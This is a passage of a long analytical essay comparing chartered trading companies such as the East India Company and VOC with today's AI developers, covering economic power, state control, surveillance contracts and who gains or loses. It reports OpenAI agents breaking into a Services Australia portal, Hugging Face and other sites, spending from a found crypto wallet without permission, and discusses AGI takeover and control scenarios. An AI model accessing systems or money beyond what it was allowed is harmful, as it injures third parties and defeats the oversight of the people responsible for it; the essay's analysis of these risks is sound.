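The VOC was in much worse condition when the Dutch state took it over. It had lost ships and cargoes in a war with Britain in the early 1780s, and the Dutch provinces had been keeping it in business with financial support, which the Nationaal Archief's *Comité Oost-Indische Compagnie* covers. In 1795 a French army helped Dutch revolutionaries overthrow the government.

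On 24 December of that year, the States General replaced the company's directors with a state committee of twenty-eight men. *Inventaris van de archieven van het Comité tot de Zaken*, Colenbrander's guide to the committee's records, dates the start of its work to 1 March 1796. The committee had separate departments for defence, trade, finance, and the government of the colonies, and it answered to the new National Assembly. The company's charter did not lapse until 31 December 1799, according to the encyclopedia article *The East Indies*.

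The Dutch state also took on the company's debts. Reynders puts them at 219 million guilders, a burden that lasted well into the nineteenth century, though some estimates are little more than half that. The country had about two million people, so the higher figure came to roughly 110 guilders per person, or more than three months' earnings for a labourer paid a guilder a day.

The Dutch government could not easily pass this debt on to its colonies in the 1790s, because Britain was seizing many of them and war had cut off much of the trade with Java. From 1830 it made Javanese villagers grow coffee, sugar and other crops for export. By the 1850s the profits supplied about a third of the Dutch state's revenue, so the Javanese helped to repay what the Dutch had first paid for the takeover.

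### The price of giving up a charter

Canada paid the Hudson's Bay Company £300,000 for its territory under an 1869 agreement. The company kept its trading posts and the land around them, and it could claim one-twentieth of the best farmland, or about 7 million acres. The land eventually became worth much more than the cash. Nobody had consulted the people who lived there. The Métis, who were of mixed Indigenous and European descent, resisted the transfer and won a new province, Manitoba, and a promise of land for their children. Many received the land late or not at all.

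Thirty years later the British government bought out the Royal Niger Company for £865,000 and promised it half of the mining royalties from a large part of northern Nigeria for ninety-nine years. British taxpayers provided the cash this time, while the royalties came from Nigerian minerals. Both companies kept trading after they stopped governing. The British South Africa Company received £3.75 million when its rule ended.

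There is a reasonable case for such payments. The companies had spent money on forts, ships and roads, and investors might refuse to fund risky ventures if a government could seize them without paying. Shareholders who expected compensation also had less reason to fight a takeover. But the payments also rewarded conquest. The East India Company's stock would have been worth far less in 1833 if its directors could not have offered Parliament the government of India. None of these settlements gave a comparable sum to the people the companies had ruled.

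### Did anyone else gain from Crown rule?

Some people besides shareholders and ministers benefited. Investors who had lent to the company's government in India got a firmer legal claim to repayment. British households got cheaper tea after 1833, although Parliament could have ended the monopoly without taking over anything else. After 1858 the government had to give Parliament a yearly account of India's revenue, spending and debts, so British voters could see much more of what was done in their name.

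The change of ruler made less difference to most Indians than the change of title suggests. The same officials collected the same land taxes. The government increased the proportion of British soldiers in the army and kept the artillery largely in their hands, mainly to prevent another rebellion. More than five million people died in the famine of 1876–78, under a viceroy who answered to a cabinet minister. Afterwards the government drew up rules for famine relief, which the company had never done, and these probably saved lives in some later shortages.

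Crown rule also exposed India more directly to British voters. The company had lost its commercial interests in 1833, but Lancashire manufacturers had votes, and they wanted India to stop taxing imported cotton. In 1879, the Indian government gave up part of this tax under pressure from Parliament, while it was at war and running a deficit. Three years later it abolished nearly all import duties except those on salt and liquor, while Indian farmers still paid the land tax.

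## Whether the comparison holds for AI developers

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, was about $31.9 trillion (Bernstein, *Three Big Numbers*, 2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of US GDP.

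Bernstein's figure dates from May. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows GDP growing at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in current dollars that summer, too slowly to change the rounded share. The 0.2 percent share overstates Anthropic's size, because GDP counts only the value that a firm adds to what it buys, and Anthropic buys a great deal of computing. The retailer Walmart sells roughly ten times as much as Anthropic without governing anyone.

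But Anthropic is growing much faster than Walmart. Its sales in the same quarter of 2025 were $1.4 billion. If they kept rising by 47 percent a quarter, as they did in the third quarter of 2026, they would reach a tenth of today's GDP in ten quarters. That is unlikely, since the growth rate had already fallen from 144 percent one quarter earlier.

### What control of an economy would require

No AI developer holds sovereign-scale power today, and sales alone would not give a developer that power. It would need at least one of the powers that made the chartered companies so hard to avoid.

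| Power | What AI developers have now | What would make it sovereign-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Fees that customers can stop paying | A charge that every business has to pay in order to operate |
| Money | No currency that people must use | Control of the only practical way to pay |
| Force | No army or police | Weapons or police systems that the government cannot take back |
| Law | Terms of use for their own products | Decisions about who may work, borrow or publish, with no court above them |
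| Essential supply | Several competing suppliers | One supplier for the systems that run hospitals, power grids and food distribution |

Control of an essential supply is the most plausible route to such power, because a developer could gain it through ordinary sales. Suppose a hospital uses one company's AI to order drugs, schedule operations and read scans. If the company doubles its price, the hospital can switch to a competitor, unless no competitors remain or switching would take six months during which it could not treat patients. Once most hospitals, banks and government offices are unable to switch, the developer can set terms for all of them.

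Competition still works against this. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company whose customers could not leave would have little reason to cut prices or offer discounts.

### Who would be in Bengal's position?

The political scientist Allison Stanger calls the power of AI firms the "AI Raj", after the name for British rule in India. In a 2025 essay, excerpted in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, she compared the East India Company with the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the US government. The company began collecting Bengal's taxes 165 years after its first charter. DOGE first asked for access to federal payment systems to look for waste, and within weeks there were reports that its staff could alter government databases. In Stanger's account, the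 promise of efficiency justified each new transfer of authority. A notice from the Berkman Klein Center quotes her warning of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns".

DOGE is an awkward example because its staff had access only as long as the president allowed it. It shows what can happen when a government invites a businessman in, not when a company takes over a public function by itself. Stanger also writes that hardly any contemporaries noticed power passing from Indian rulers to the company. That is not true of London, where the news of Bengal's revenue sent the company's stock up within months and the Commons voted for an inquiry the same year.

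In her more recent essay, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger 2026), Stanger concludes that people who use AI have "no exit and no voice". One firm trains the model, owns the machines and can rewrite the rules whenever it likes. A user who has spent months correcting and informing a system cannot take that history to another provider.

Someone who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another the same afternoon, so "no exit" is too strong for now. They lose their history when they switch, though, and that loss will grow as people entrust more of their work to these systems. Stanger proposes making the history portable, as phone numbers are when people change carriers. She also wants libraries and other local institutions to run AI systems in a network that she estimates would cost $50 to $75 billion over five years. This would protect people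 by giving them an alternative, as tea smugglers illegally did for British households, without relying on the state to restrain the firms.

*The Invisible Charter*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is about people outside an AI company's home country, in countries that cannot audit, copy or refuse the systems the company sells them. It describes a sequence in which a country first relies on a company's technology, then absorbs the company's norms, and finally loses control over how its people get and use knowledge. It proposes distributing computing power more fairly, requiring disclosure of how the systems behave, and guaranteeing a right to switch.

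These two versions of the comparison give Americans opposite roles. Stanger compares American users to the Bengalis, while *The Invisible Charter* compares poorer countries to them. That would put Americans in the position of the British, with a home state that might protect them. Someone who accepts both versions has to believe that American citizenship gives only limited protection against an AI company.

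Other comparisons are looser. *Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) finds that today's technology firms resemble the Dutch East India Company, the Mississippi Company and the South Sea Company in having monopoly power, speculative investors, a promise of innovation and government backing. Many nineteenth-century railway companies would also fit that description, and a government contract with Amazon is a very different kind of backing from a licence to make war.

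William Dalrymple, the historian of the East India Company, drew the comparison in an August 2026 essay in the New York Times. According to Common Dreams, he concluded that "states can master corporations", even those with armies, but complained that today's governments lack the nerve to do so. He noted that technology firms have no armies of their own.

He wrote that about one member of Parliament in twenty sat on the East India Company's board. That cannot be right for any single Parliament, because it would mean 28 men in a House of 558, and the board had only 24 seats. His conclusion is sound but incomplete. Britain did gain control of the company, a century after Plassey, and charged most of the cost to India. Americans could not count on another country to pay for bringing AI developers under control.

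### Milei's reply to Harari

In June 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and President Javier Milei of Argentina disagreed publicly about the Dutch East India Company. Milei wanted to give legal personhood to companies that AI systems run without human managers, which would let those companies own property and be sued. Harari objected, and Milei answered him on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), from Argentina's Office of the President.

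According to Milei, Harari argued that an AI manager may behave recklessly because AI systems are good at finding loopholes and cannot be sent to prison. Harari also cited Jayakarta, the Javanese town that the Dutch company burned in 1619 before building Batavia there. Milei replied that the company had armies and made treaties because the Dutch state had given it those powers, so "it was the State that caused and allowed the abuse". He argued that a company under ordinary law is different because a court can seize its assets or dissolve it.

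Milei is largely right about the Dutch company. The States General put powers of war and government into its first charter, and could have left them out. His argument fits the English company less well. Its right to tax Bengal came from the Mughal emperor, not from London. The company was under English law throughout, and Parliament could legally have ended its monopoly in 1781 but chose not to because it needed the company's army.

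An AI developer could also run hospitals and payment systems without a grant of sovereign power, as long as it had customers. Courts could still apply ordinary law to it, but a judge might hesitate to dissolve the company if that would stop the payment system the next morning.

Milei also argued that AI makes it easier to start a business, so firms should become smaller and more numerous. That may be true of companies that use AI, but it is much less likely for those that train the most capable models, because training takes enormous computing power.

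### What an AI developer needs from its home state

An AI developer depends on its home state in more ways than the East India Company did, although it has no exclusive charter to lose. It needs chips, electricity, permission to build data centres, and courts that will enforce its contracts. According to Nolan, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals thirteen years of sales at its third-quarter rate. A government could hurt the company within months by delaying its power connections or its chips.

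Most of these things come from other companies, however, so the government would have to act through chip makers, cloud providers and electricity firms, some of which are abroad. It would also have to find a threat that would not hurt the public as much as it hurt the developer.

A developer's obvious response is to threaten to move abroad. It cannot move its data centres, but it could copy a trained model, which is a set of files, to another continent in a day. The model would be useful there only if the new host country had enough chips and electricity, and many of the engineers would have to move too. The threat would be more convincing from a company that already rented computing in several countries than from one whose machines were all in one country. For now, commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars tie the largest developers to the places where they are building.

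The US government has less financial leverage over Anthropic than the British government had over the East India Company in 1773, when the company needed a rescue loan. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, more than eight times its operating expenses for the quarter. But its spending commitments are much larger than $146.6 billion. If sales disappointed, it could have to ask Washington for help, and the government could then set conditions if it were willing to, as Lord North's government did.

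### Knowledge without the voyage

Distance no longer obstructs oversight as it did when it took ten months to send a question to Calcutta and get an answer. An American official can reach the headquarters of any large US developer by the next day and, if the law allows it, read the company's messages.

The remaining difference is that nobody fully understands how AI systems work. The directors in London could read an order from the governor of Bengal and know what it meant, even if the news was half a year old. An AI model consists of billions of numbers adjusted in training, and its developers cannot reliably predict from them what it will do in a new situation. They test and watch it, which is more like getting to know an employee than auditing accounts, so a government inspector who sees everything the company sees may still miss a serious fault.

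Stanger's 2025 essay adds that a congressional hearing takes months to arrange and report, while a company can change its software overnight. Inspectors may therefore finish a careful study of a model after people have stopped using it. News of the East India Company's conduct was slow to arrive, whereas news of an AI developer's conduct arrives at once but goes out of date before anyone can act on it.

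Citizens also may not know what their government knows about these companies. In the 1620s the Dutch government allowed nine large shareholders to see the VOC's accounts under an oath of secrecy. According to Stanger, US developers have offered the government early access to their models since June 2026 under a framework that relies on classified tests and that the government will not publish. Secrecy may be sensible when the tests concern weapons, but voters cannot judge whether officials are protecting them if they do not know what the officials found.

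### Officials who need the firms

The East India Company secured much of its safety by lending to the British government. No AI developer could do the same with the US government, which owes about $32 trillion, as much as the economy produces in a year, according to Fortune's *U.S. debt now equals the whole economy* (2026). All of Anthropic's available money would cover less than half of 1 percent of that debt. The US government borrows from so many investors that it does not need loans from an AI developer, much as Britain stopped needing the East India Company's loans once it could sell government bonds called consols.

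Money still matters in elections, where much smaller sums can have a large effect, and AI companies and their investors have become major donors. In the long run, governments' reliance on the firms' products could matter more. If the tax office, the army and the courts all run on one developer's systems, the officials who are supposed to supervise that developer cannot do their own work without it, which gives it influence over them without bribery.

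In June 2025, the US Army commissioned technology executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Dalrymple thought this put them ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts in one respect, but Robert Clive also held a king's commission as a lieutenant colonel when he fought at Plassey. This overlap between company and state did not stop the Commons from investigating Clive, though it may help to explain why they also thanked him.

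Governments also need advice from people who do not work for the developers. Stanger once thought universities could provide it, but she changed her mind because leading universities now rely on AI companies for computing power and research credits. Many professors disagree with companies that supply their laboratories, but it is harder for a university to write binding rules for those companies.

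### Could a government take control in time?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, might end up ruling the world. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The scenario depends on a large intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves them and progress becomes extremely fast. Whoever controlled the resulting system might be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army quickly and disarm every other power.

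Forethought compares three possible owners: a private company, one government, and a group of governments. It thinks the company is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's home state starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can seize it, or threaten to, once the danger is clear.

The government's advantage in force is a good reason to doubt that a company could defeat the United States, but a weaker reason to expect the government to protect citizens. The advantage exists at the start, and in Forethought's own scenario it might not last long. To use it, the government has to notice the danger in time, agree on what to do and accept the consequences. George III's ministers could easily have arrested every director of the East India Company. They left the company in charge because it was paying for the army in India, and because they could not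 agree on who should appoint its officials.

How much a government would lose by acting against an AI developer depends heavily on how many developers there are. If four companies sell similar systems, the government can close one and let its customers move to the others. When Parliament took the South Sea directors' estates in 1721, the British Treasury went on collecting taxes. In 1720 the French regent dismissed John Law but soon had to take him back, because Law's company managed France's money and collected its taxes. A government that waits until one developer runs most of the economy will depend on it as the regent depended on Law, however strong its army is.

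Seizing the company and keeping its systems running would be less disruptive than shutting it down. It should also be easier in one way than it was in India, where the Crown had to take over an army whose soldiers objected to the terms and wanted a bounty. But a model's behavior depends on its training, and Forethought expects that a privately built AGI would, by default, follow either the chief executive or the company's governing structure. Officials who occupied the company's buildings might therefore find that the system still followed someone else's instructions.

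Forethought would prefer democratic governments to build AGI together. It suggests a temporary arrangement that they would have to renegotiate after some years, as the countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat did. The East India Company's charters also had expiry dates. These dates helped the public in 1813 and 1833, but before that ministers had repeatedly sold the company renewals. An expiry date for an AGI project would help only if the governments could still do without the project when the date came.

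### A state that no longer needs its citizens

If the home state does control the developer, it might use that control for its own benefit, as Charles I did when he took the East India Company's pepper. Two works from 2025 argue that advanced AI would make this more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because they cannot run without them. A government needs people to work, pay taxes and fight, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even where elections are weak. AI that did the work, produced the revenue and protected the government would remove these reasons one by one. This could happen without anyone seizing power, because each company that replaced its staff and each ministry that automated an office would be making a sensible decision. People might find only later that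 their votes were the only influence they still had over the government.

Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect schools and roads, because its income does not depend on what its people can do. If most of a country's income came from AI systems, its government and largest companies would be tempted to do the same. In recent years, more than four-fifths of US federal revenue has come from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. If wages collapsed and the profits of a few AI developers replaced them as the tax base, Congress would have to give much more weight to those developers' interests and somewhat less to everyone else's.

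The companies' history gives this argument some support. Most English people had no vote in 1719, but weavers could stop work and riot, and Parliament gave them the calico ban two years later. Fear of riots also helped the northern merchants in 1812. People whose labour nobody needed would be unable to strike, though they could still riot.

The Netherlands is a counterexample. In the 1850s its government got about a third of its revenue from Java, where Dutch voters did none of the work, yet it did not neglect the Dutch. A new constitution had made the lower house directly elected in 1848, and the money from Java helped to repay debt, lower taxes and build railways. The people who grew the crops had no vote and got very little. However, the Dutch state still needed Dutch workers and soldiers, and two-thirds of its revenue came from elsewhere, so it was far from the feared situation of a state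 that does not need its citizens.

Milei objects to this kind of pessimism, arguing that an economy of haves and have-nots would stall because the have-nots could not buy what the machines produced. That would be true if companies could sell only to ordinary households, but they can also sell to each other, to governments and to the rich. An economy could grow for a long time by building more data centres and power stations.

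The best protection that citizens of a democracy would have is the right to vote, which does not depend on having a job. Most of the East India Company's countrymen could not vote. No one knows whether the vote would be enough on its own, because every democracy so far has also needed its citizens' labour.

### No ocean in between

Distance protected Londoners from the East India Company, but it would not protect Americans from an American AI developer. The developer's home country is usually one of its first and largest markets, its systems work wherever there is an internet connection, and its own government is likely to be an early customer. If the developer came to control any economy, the American economy would likely be among the first.

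The closest historical case is therefore France in 1720, where being French did not protect people from Law's company. But Law was a minister who could make it illegal to refuse his notes, which no AI developer can do. Americans also have courts and an elected legislature, which the regent's subjects lacked.

Citizens of the developer's own country would keep one advantage over foreigners. If an American company cut off a hospital in Ohio, the hospital could go to an American court the same day, and its congressman would have a political reason to help. A hospital in Nairobi would have to persuade its own government, which might not be able to make the company do anything. *The Invisible Charter* is about people in the Nairobi hospital's position. Distance would protect neither hospital, so the difference between them would be what their governments could do.

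### The oil companies as a rival comparison

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) looks for lessons in the struggle over oil. It describes governments that want their citizens' data stored at home, cloud services under their own jurisdiction, and models that work in local languages. Canada, for example, presents public investment in domestic computing as the only way to stay competitive and independent. These governments want authority over data and infrastructure tied to their territory and identity, as well as economic security and growth.

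Oil companies are in some ways a better match for AI developers than the East India Company is. They sold something that whole economies came to need, mostly without governing anyone. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, founded in 1909, produced oil in Iran. The British government bought a majority of its shares in 1914 to secure fuel for the navy. By the late 1940s, the company was paying more in British taxes than in royalties to Iran. British taxpayers gained because their government owned a large share of the company and also taxed it, an arrangement that ministers never managed with the East India Company.

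Iran nationalised the oil industry in 1951. It had the wells and a huge refinery, but it could hardly sell any oil because the company organised a boycott. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and a group of Western companies took over production. Other countries did better later. Saudi Arabia, for example, bought out the American owners of Aramco in stages and completed the purchase in 1980.

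A government that seized an AI data centre would face some of the difficulties Iran did. It would have the machines but would still need new chips and people who could train the next model, and the old model would lose value much faster than an oil well. The United States would be in a stronger position than Iran was, because it is home to the leading companies and many of the machines. No foreign power could easily organise a boycott against it.

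The chartered companies suggest that the home state may be unable or unwilling to control the firm. Many governments did gain control of their oil, and the question became how they used the money. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy with a good tax service when it discovered its first large oil field in 1969, and it has remained a stable democracy.

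If Norway's experience with oil is a fair guide, Americans would be better protected if their courts, elections and tax laws were already strong before the AI money arrived. But Norway's oil industry never made Norwegian workers unnecessary, as AI might do to American workers. Neither oil nor the chartered companies provide evidence of how a democracy would treat its citizens once their work was no longer needed.

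## How AI firms treat citizens at home and abroad

AI developers do not govern anyone yet, but they already sign contracts with their home government, cause accidents, and sell to people in most of the world. If being American gives someone an advantage in dealing with these firms, there should be some sign of it by now.

### Whom the surveillance limits covered

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company's military contracts had never included using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He added that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

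The Pentagon demanded contracts that allowed "any lawful use". By Amodei's account, it threatened to drop Anthropic and to declare it a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of military work. It also threatened to make the company remove its limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance therefore protected people at home, though the exact group depends on the wording. An appeals court order from April, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), describes the forbidden use as "mass domestic surveillance". The same court's September opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), calls it "mass surveillance of Americans". The first phrase might cover a German student in Ohio but not an American living in Berlin, the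 second might do the reverse, and neither protected a German in Berlin.

The limit on autonomous weapons had no such boundary. Amodei justified it mainly by arguing that unreliable weapons would endanger American troops and civilians. But American forces do most of their fighting abroad, so foreign civilians probably had the most to gain from the limit.

A Pentagon spokesman quoted by DW answered that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in using AI for it. Amodei thought the law allowed more surveillance than this answer suggested. An agency can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine millions of these records into a detailed picture of each person's life. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology also said, in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*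 (2026), that US law neither restricted nor prohibited this kind of surveillance.

The Pentagon had a better argument about authority. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, wrote that control of the military belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Anthropic is unelected, and a supplier that can refuse one use in peacetime might refuse another during a war. Congress could have settled the matter by closing the gap in the law, but it had not.

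### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons. In American surveillance law, US persons include citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, as well as American companies.

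Critics thought this could allow surveillance with purchased data. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition stating that its AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new wording also covered deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data.

Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* discusses what surveillance the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" might still allow. An agency might buy the location records of 100 million phones, most of them belonging to Americans, to look for foreign spies. It could then say that it was not deliberately tracking the Americans, even though its AI had processed all their movements.

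Foreigners abroad got much less from the agreement. The published terms require a defined foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information, which Pentagon directives already required. Foreigners may benefit more from OpenAI's statement that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement. Because the NSA mainly spies on foreigners, its exclusion keeps OpenAI's models out of a lot of foreign surveillance for now.

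OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, welcomed the revised wording but argued that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, counted civilians in conflict zones among the biggest losers. She expected secrecy to make it much harder to learn how military AI affects them.

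On surveillance, there is a clear difference between home nationals and foreigners, which the developers did not invent. American law already gives US persons more protection than foreigners abroad, much as the East India Company's charters confined its wars to non-Christian peoples. But the dispute does not fit the argument that a home state protects its citizens from a company, because here the company asked for a limit that would have protected Americans from their own government, and the government punished it for asking.

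### Where the lawsuits stand

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Within days, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products, giving them 180 days to do so. The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

Anthropic has done better in California, where a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction (*Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that in the summer the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

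The court of appeals in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

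A victory for Anthropic would do little for Americans' privacy. The judges have to decide whether the Pentagon could blacklist the company, which they can do without ruling on what the Pentagon may do with purchased data. The Pentagon could still buy AI from a developer that set no limits, and Amodei himself accepted that it could choose its contractors.

### An email to Services Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. (The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had at first dated the breach to 18 July.)

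OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding out about it. It sent the message at 2.42 in the morning to an address where the public reports security problems. Australia was responsible for part of the delay, because nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon and the prime minister's office did not hear for another week.

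The agent read some internal files and created a test file, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long". Albanese also said an inquiry would consider criminal charges.

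An American victim heard much sooner. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported the hack publicly the next day.

But other American targets were treated no better than Australia. Transluce, a research group that studies AI oversight, found that the agents had also attacked Data USA, which publishes US government statistics, and the digital library of the University of New Mexico. Neither attack was public until Transluce described it on 23 September, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI may have told the two organisations privately before then.

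Slow discovery explains many of the delays. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four cases from June that OpenAI made public in October. The company learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it without permission.

Whether OpenAI disclosed an incident also depended on what kind it was. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security breach, which has established disclosure procedures. In a separate incident, its agents had written to several websites, and OpenAI treated this as another example of a model misbehaving, according to SiliconANGLE. It had no standard for reporting such misbehavior. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company knew about this incident for weeks without disclosing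 it.

These cases do not show whether OpenAI told Americans sooner because they were American. There are too few of them, and the attack on Hugging Face was more serious than the one on the Medicare portal. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). If the company published the date of each breach, discovery and notice, anyone could test this better by comparing the delays by country.

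Australia was also in a much stronger position than the people the East India Company ruled, who had to reach London to sue its officials there. Albanese could speak to Altman directly, and his government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. It is less clear whether a prosecution could succeed in either Australia or the United States, because computer crime laws in both countries generally require someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI said its models had done things it did not intend.

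### Subscribers in an American court

Chatbot subscribers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the United States on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had broken competition law by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, published that month. The filing shows only that the subscribers could bring a case. A win might also discourage cooperation on safety that other Americans may want from developers.

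A subscriber in Sydney would find it harder to bring the same claim in the United States. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), foreign companies that had overpaid for vitamins abroad tried to sue a price-fixing cartel under US law. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue if their losses were independent of the cartel's effects in America. This rule depends on where the harm occurred, so it could also bar a claim by an American who bought a subscription while living in Australia.

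Living in the United States is not always an advantage. OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 required American customers to take most disputes to private arbitration and barred them from joining class actions, while customers in the European Union could go to their local courts.

### Where the gains and costs fall

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The United States has about 340 million people, so at least 860 million users live elsewhere. Some pay less than Americans do for the same plan, which OpenAI launched in India in 2025 at 399 rupees a month (about $4.60) and in the United States in January 2026 at $8. The English company's own countrymen also paid more for tea in 1766 than people in Holland did, but that was because the company had a monopoly, whereas OpenAI set a lower price in a poorer country.

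AI firms deny some foreigners access altogether for political reasons. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The US government can also interrupt access, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks.

**Jobs.** The best-paid work is in the United States, where the largest developers have their headquarters. Who is losing work is much less clear. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60 percent of jobs in rich countries and 26 percent in poor ones, and that about half of the affected jobs in rich countries might benefit. These figures cover jobs that AI could change rather than actual job losses, so they cannot show whether American workers have done better or worse than others.

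The US government collects income tax from AI developers' highly paid staff. It may get little tax on profits for now, since Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Other governments mainly tax what their own residents buy. An Australian who subscribes to ChatGPT, for example, pays a 10 percent sales tax to the Australian government.

Who gains from owning shares in AI firms depends more on wealth than on nationality. SoftBank of Japan and a fund from Abu Dhabi have invested in OpenAI, and the state funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Singaporeans therefore have an indirect stake in Anthropic through their government, while an American with no savings has none. The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares that Americans hold.

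Higher power bills are the clearest cost at home. PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in thirteen states and Washington, D.C., and holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent market monitor blamed data centres for $23.1 billion of the cost of three annual auctions covering June 2025 to May 2028. If households paid all of it, that would be about $115 per person a year. But businesses will pay some of it, and many of the data centres do work other than AI. Anthropic promised in early 2026 to cover the price increases that its data centres caused for consumers.

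Foreigners who live near data centres bear this cost too. In Ireland, data centres used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024. Who bears the cost depends more on location than on citizenship, but because so many of the new data centres are in the United States, Americans pay a large part of the cost of a service whose users mostly live elsewhere.

### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting foreigners own part of the companies that might build AGI. One or more companies would develop it under the laws of a host country, with shares on sale to investors everywhere, including individuals, pension funds and foreign governments. The host government would tax and regulate the companies but respect the shareholders' rights. Countries that expected to profit from the companies would have less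 reason to sabotage the project or race to build their own AGI.

The plan has the advantage of using existing institutions. Ordinary stock markets already come close to it whenever an AI developer lists its shares. But investors gain only in proportion to what they put in. If the shares rise tenfold, someone with $10,000 in them makes $90,000, while someone with no savings makes nothing and may also lose their job. Governments could buy shares for their people, as Singapore's has, but the poorest countries could afford very few.

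Shares also benefit foreigners without protecting them much. Dutch investors owned a sizeable part of the English East India Company's stock in the eighteenth century, but Parliament could still limit their dividends. Foreign shareholders in an AGI company would likewise depend on the host government to honour their rights, with far more money at stake. Founders can also keep control by selling shares with few votes or none.

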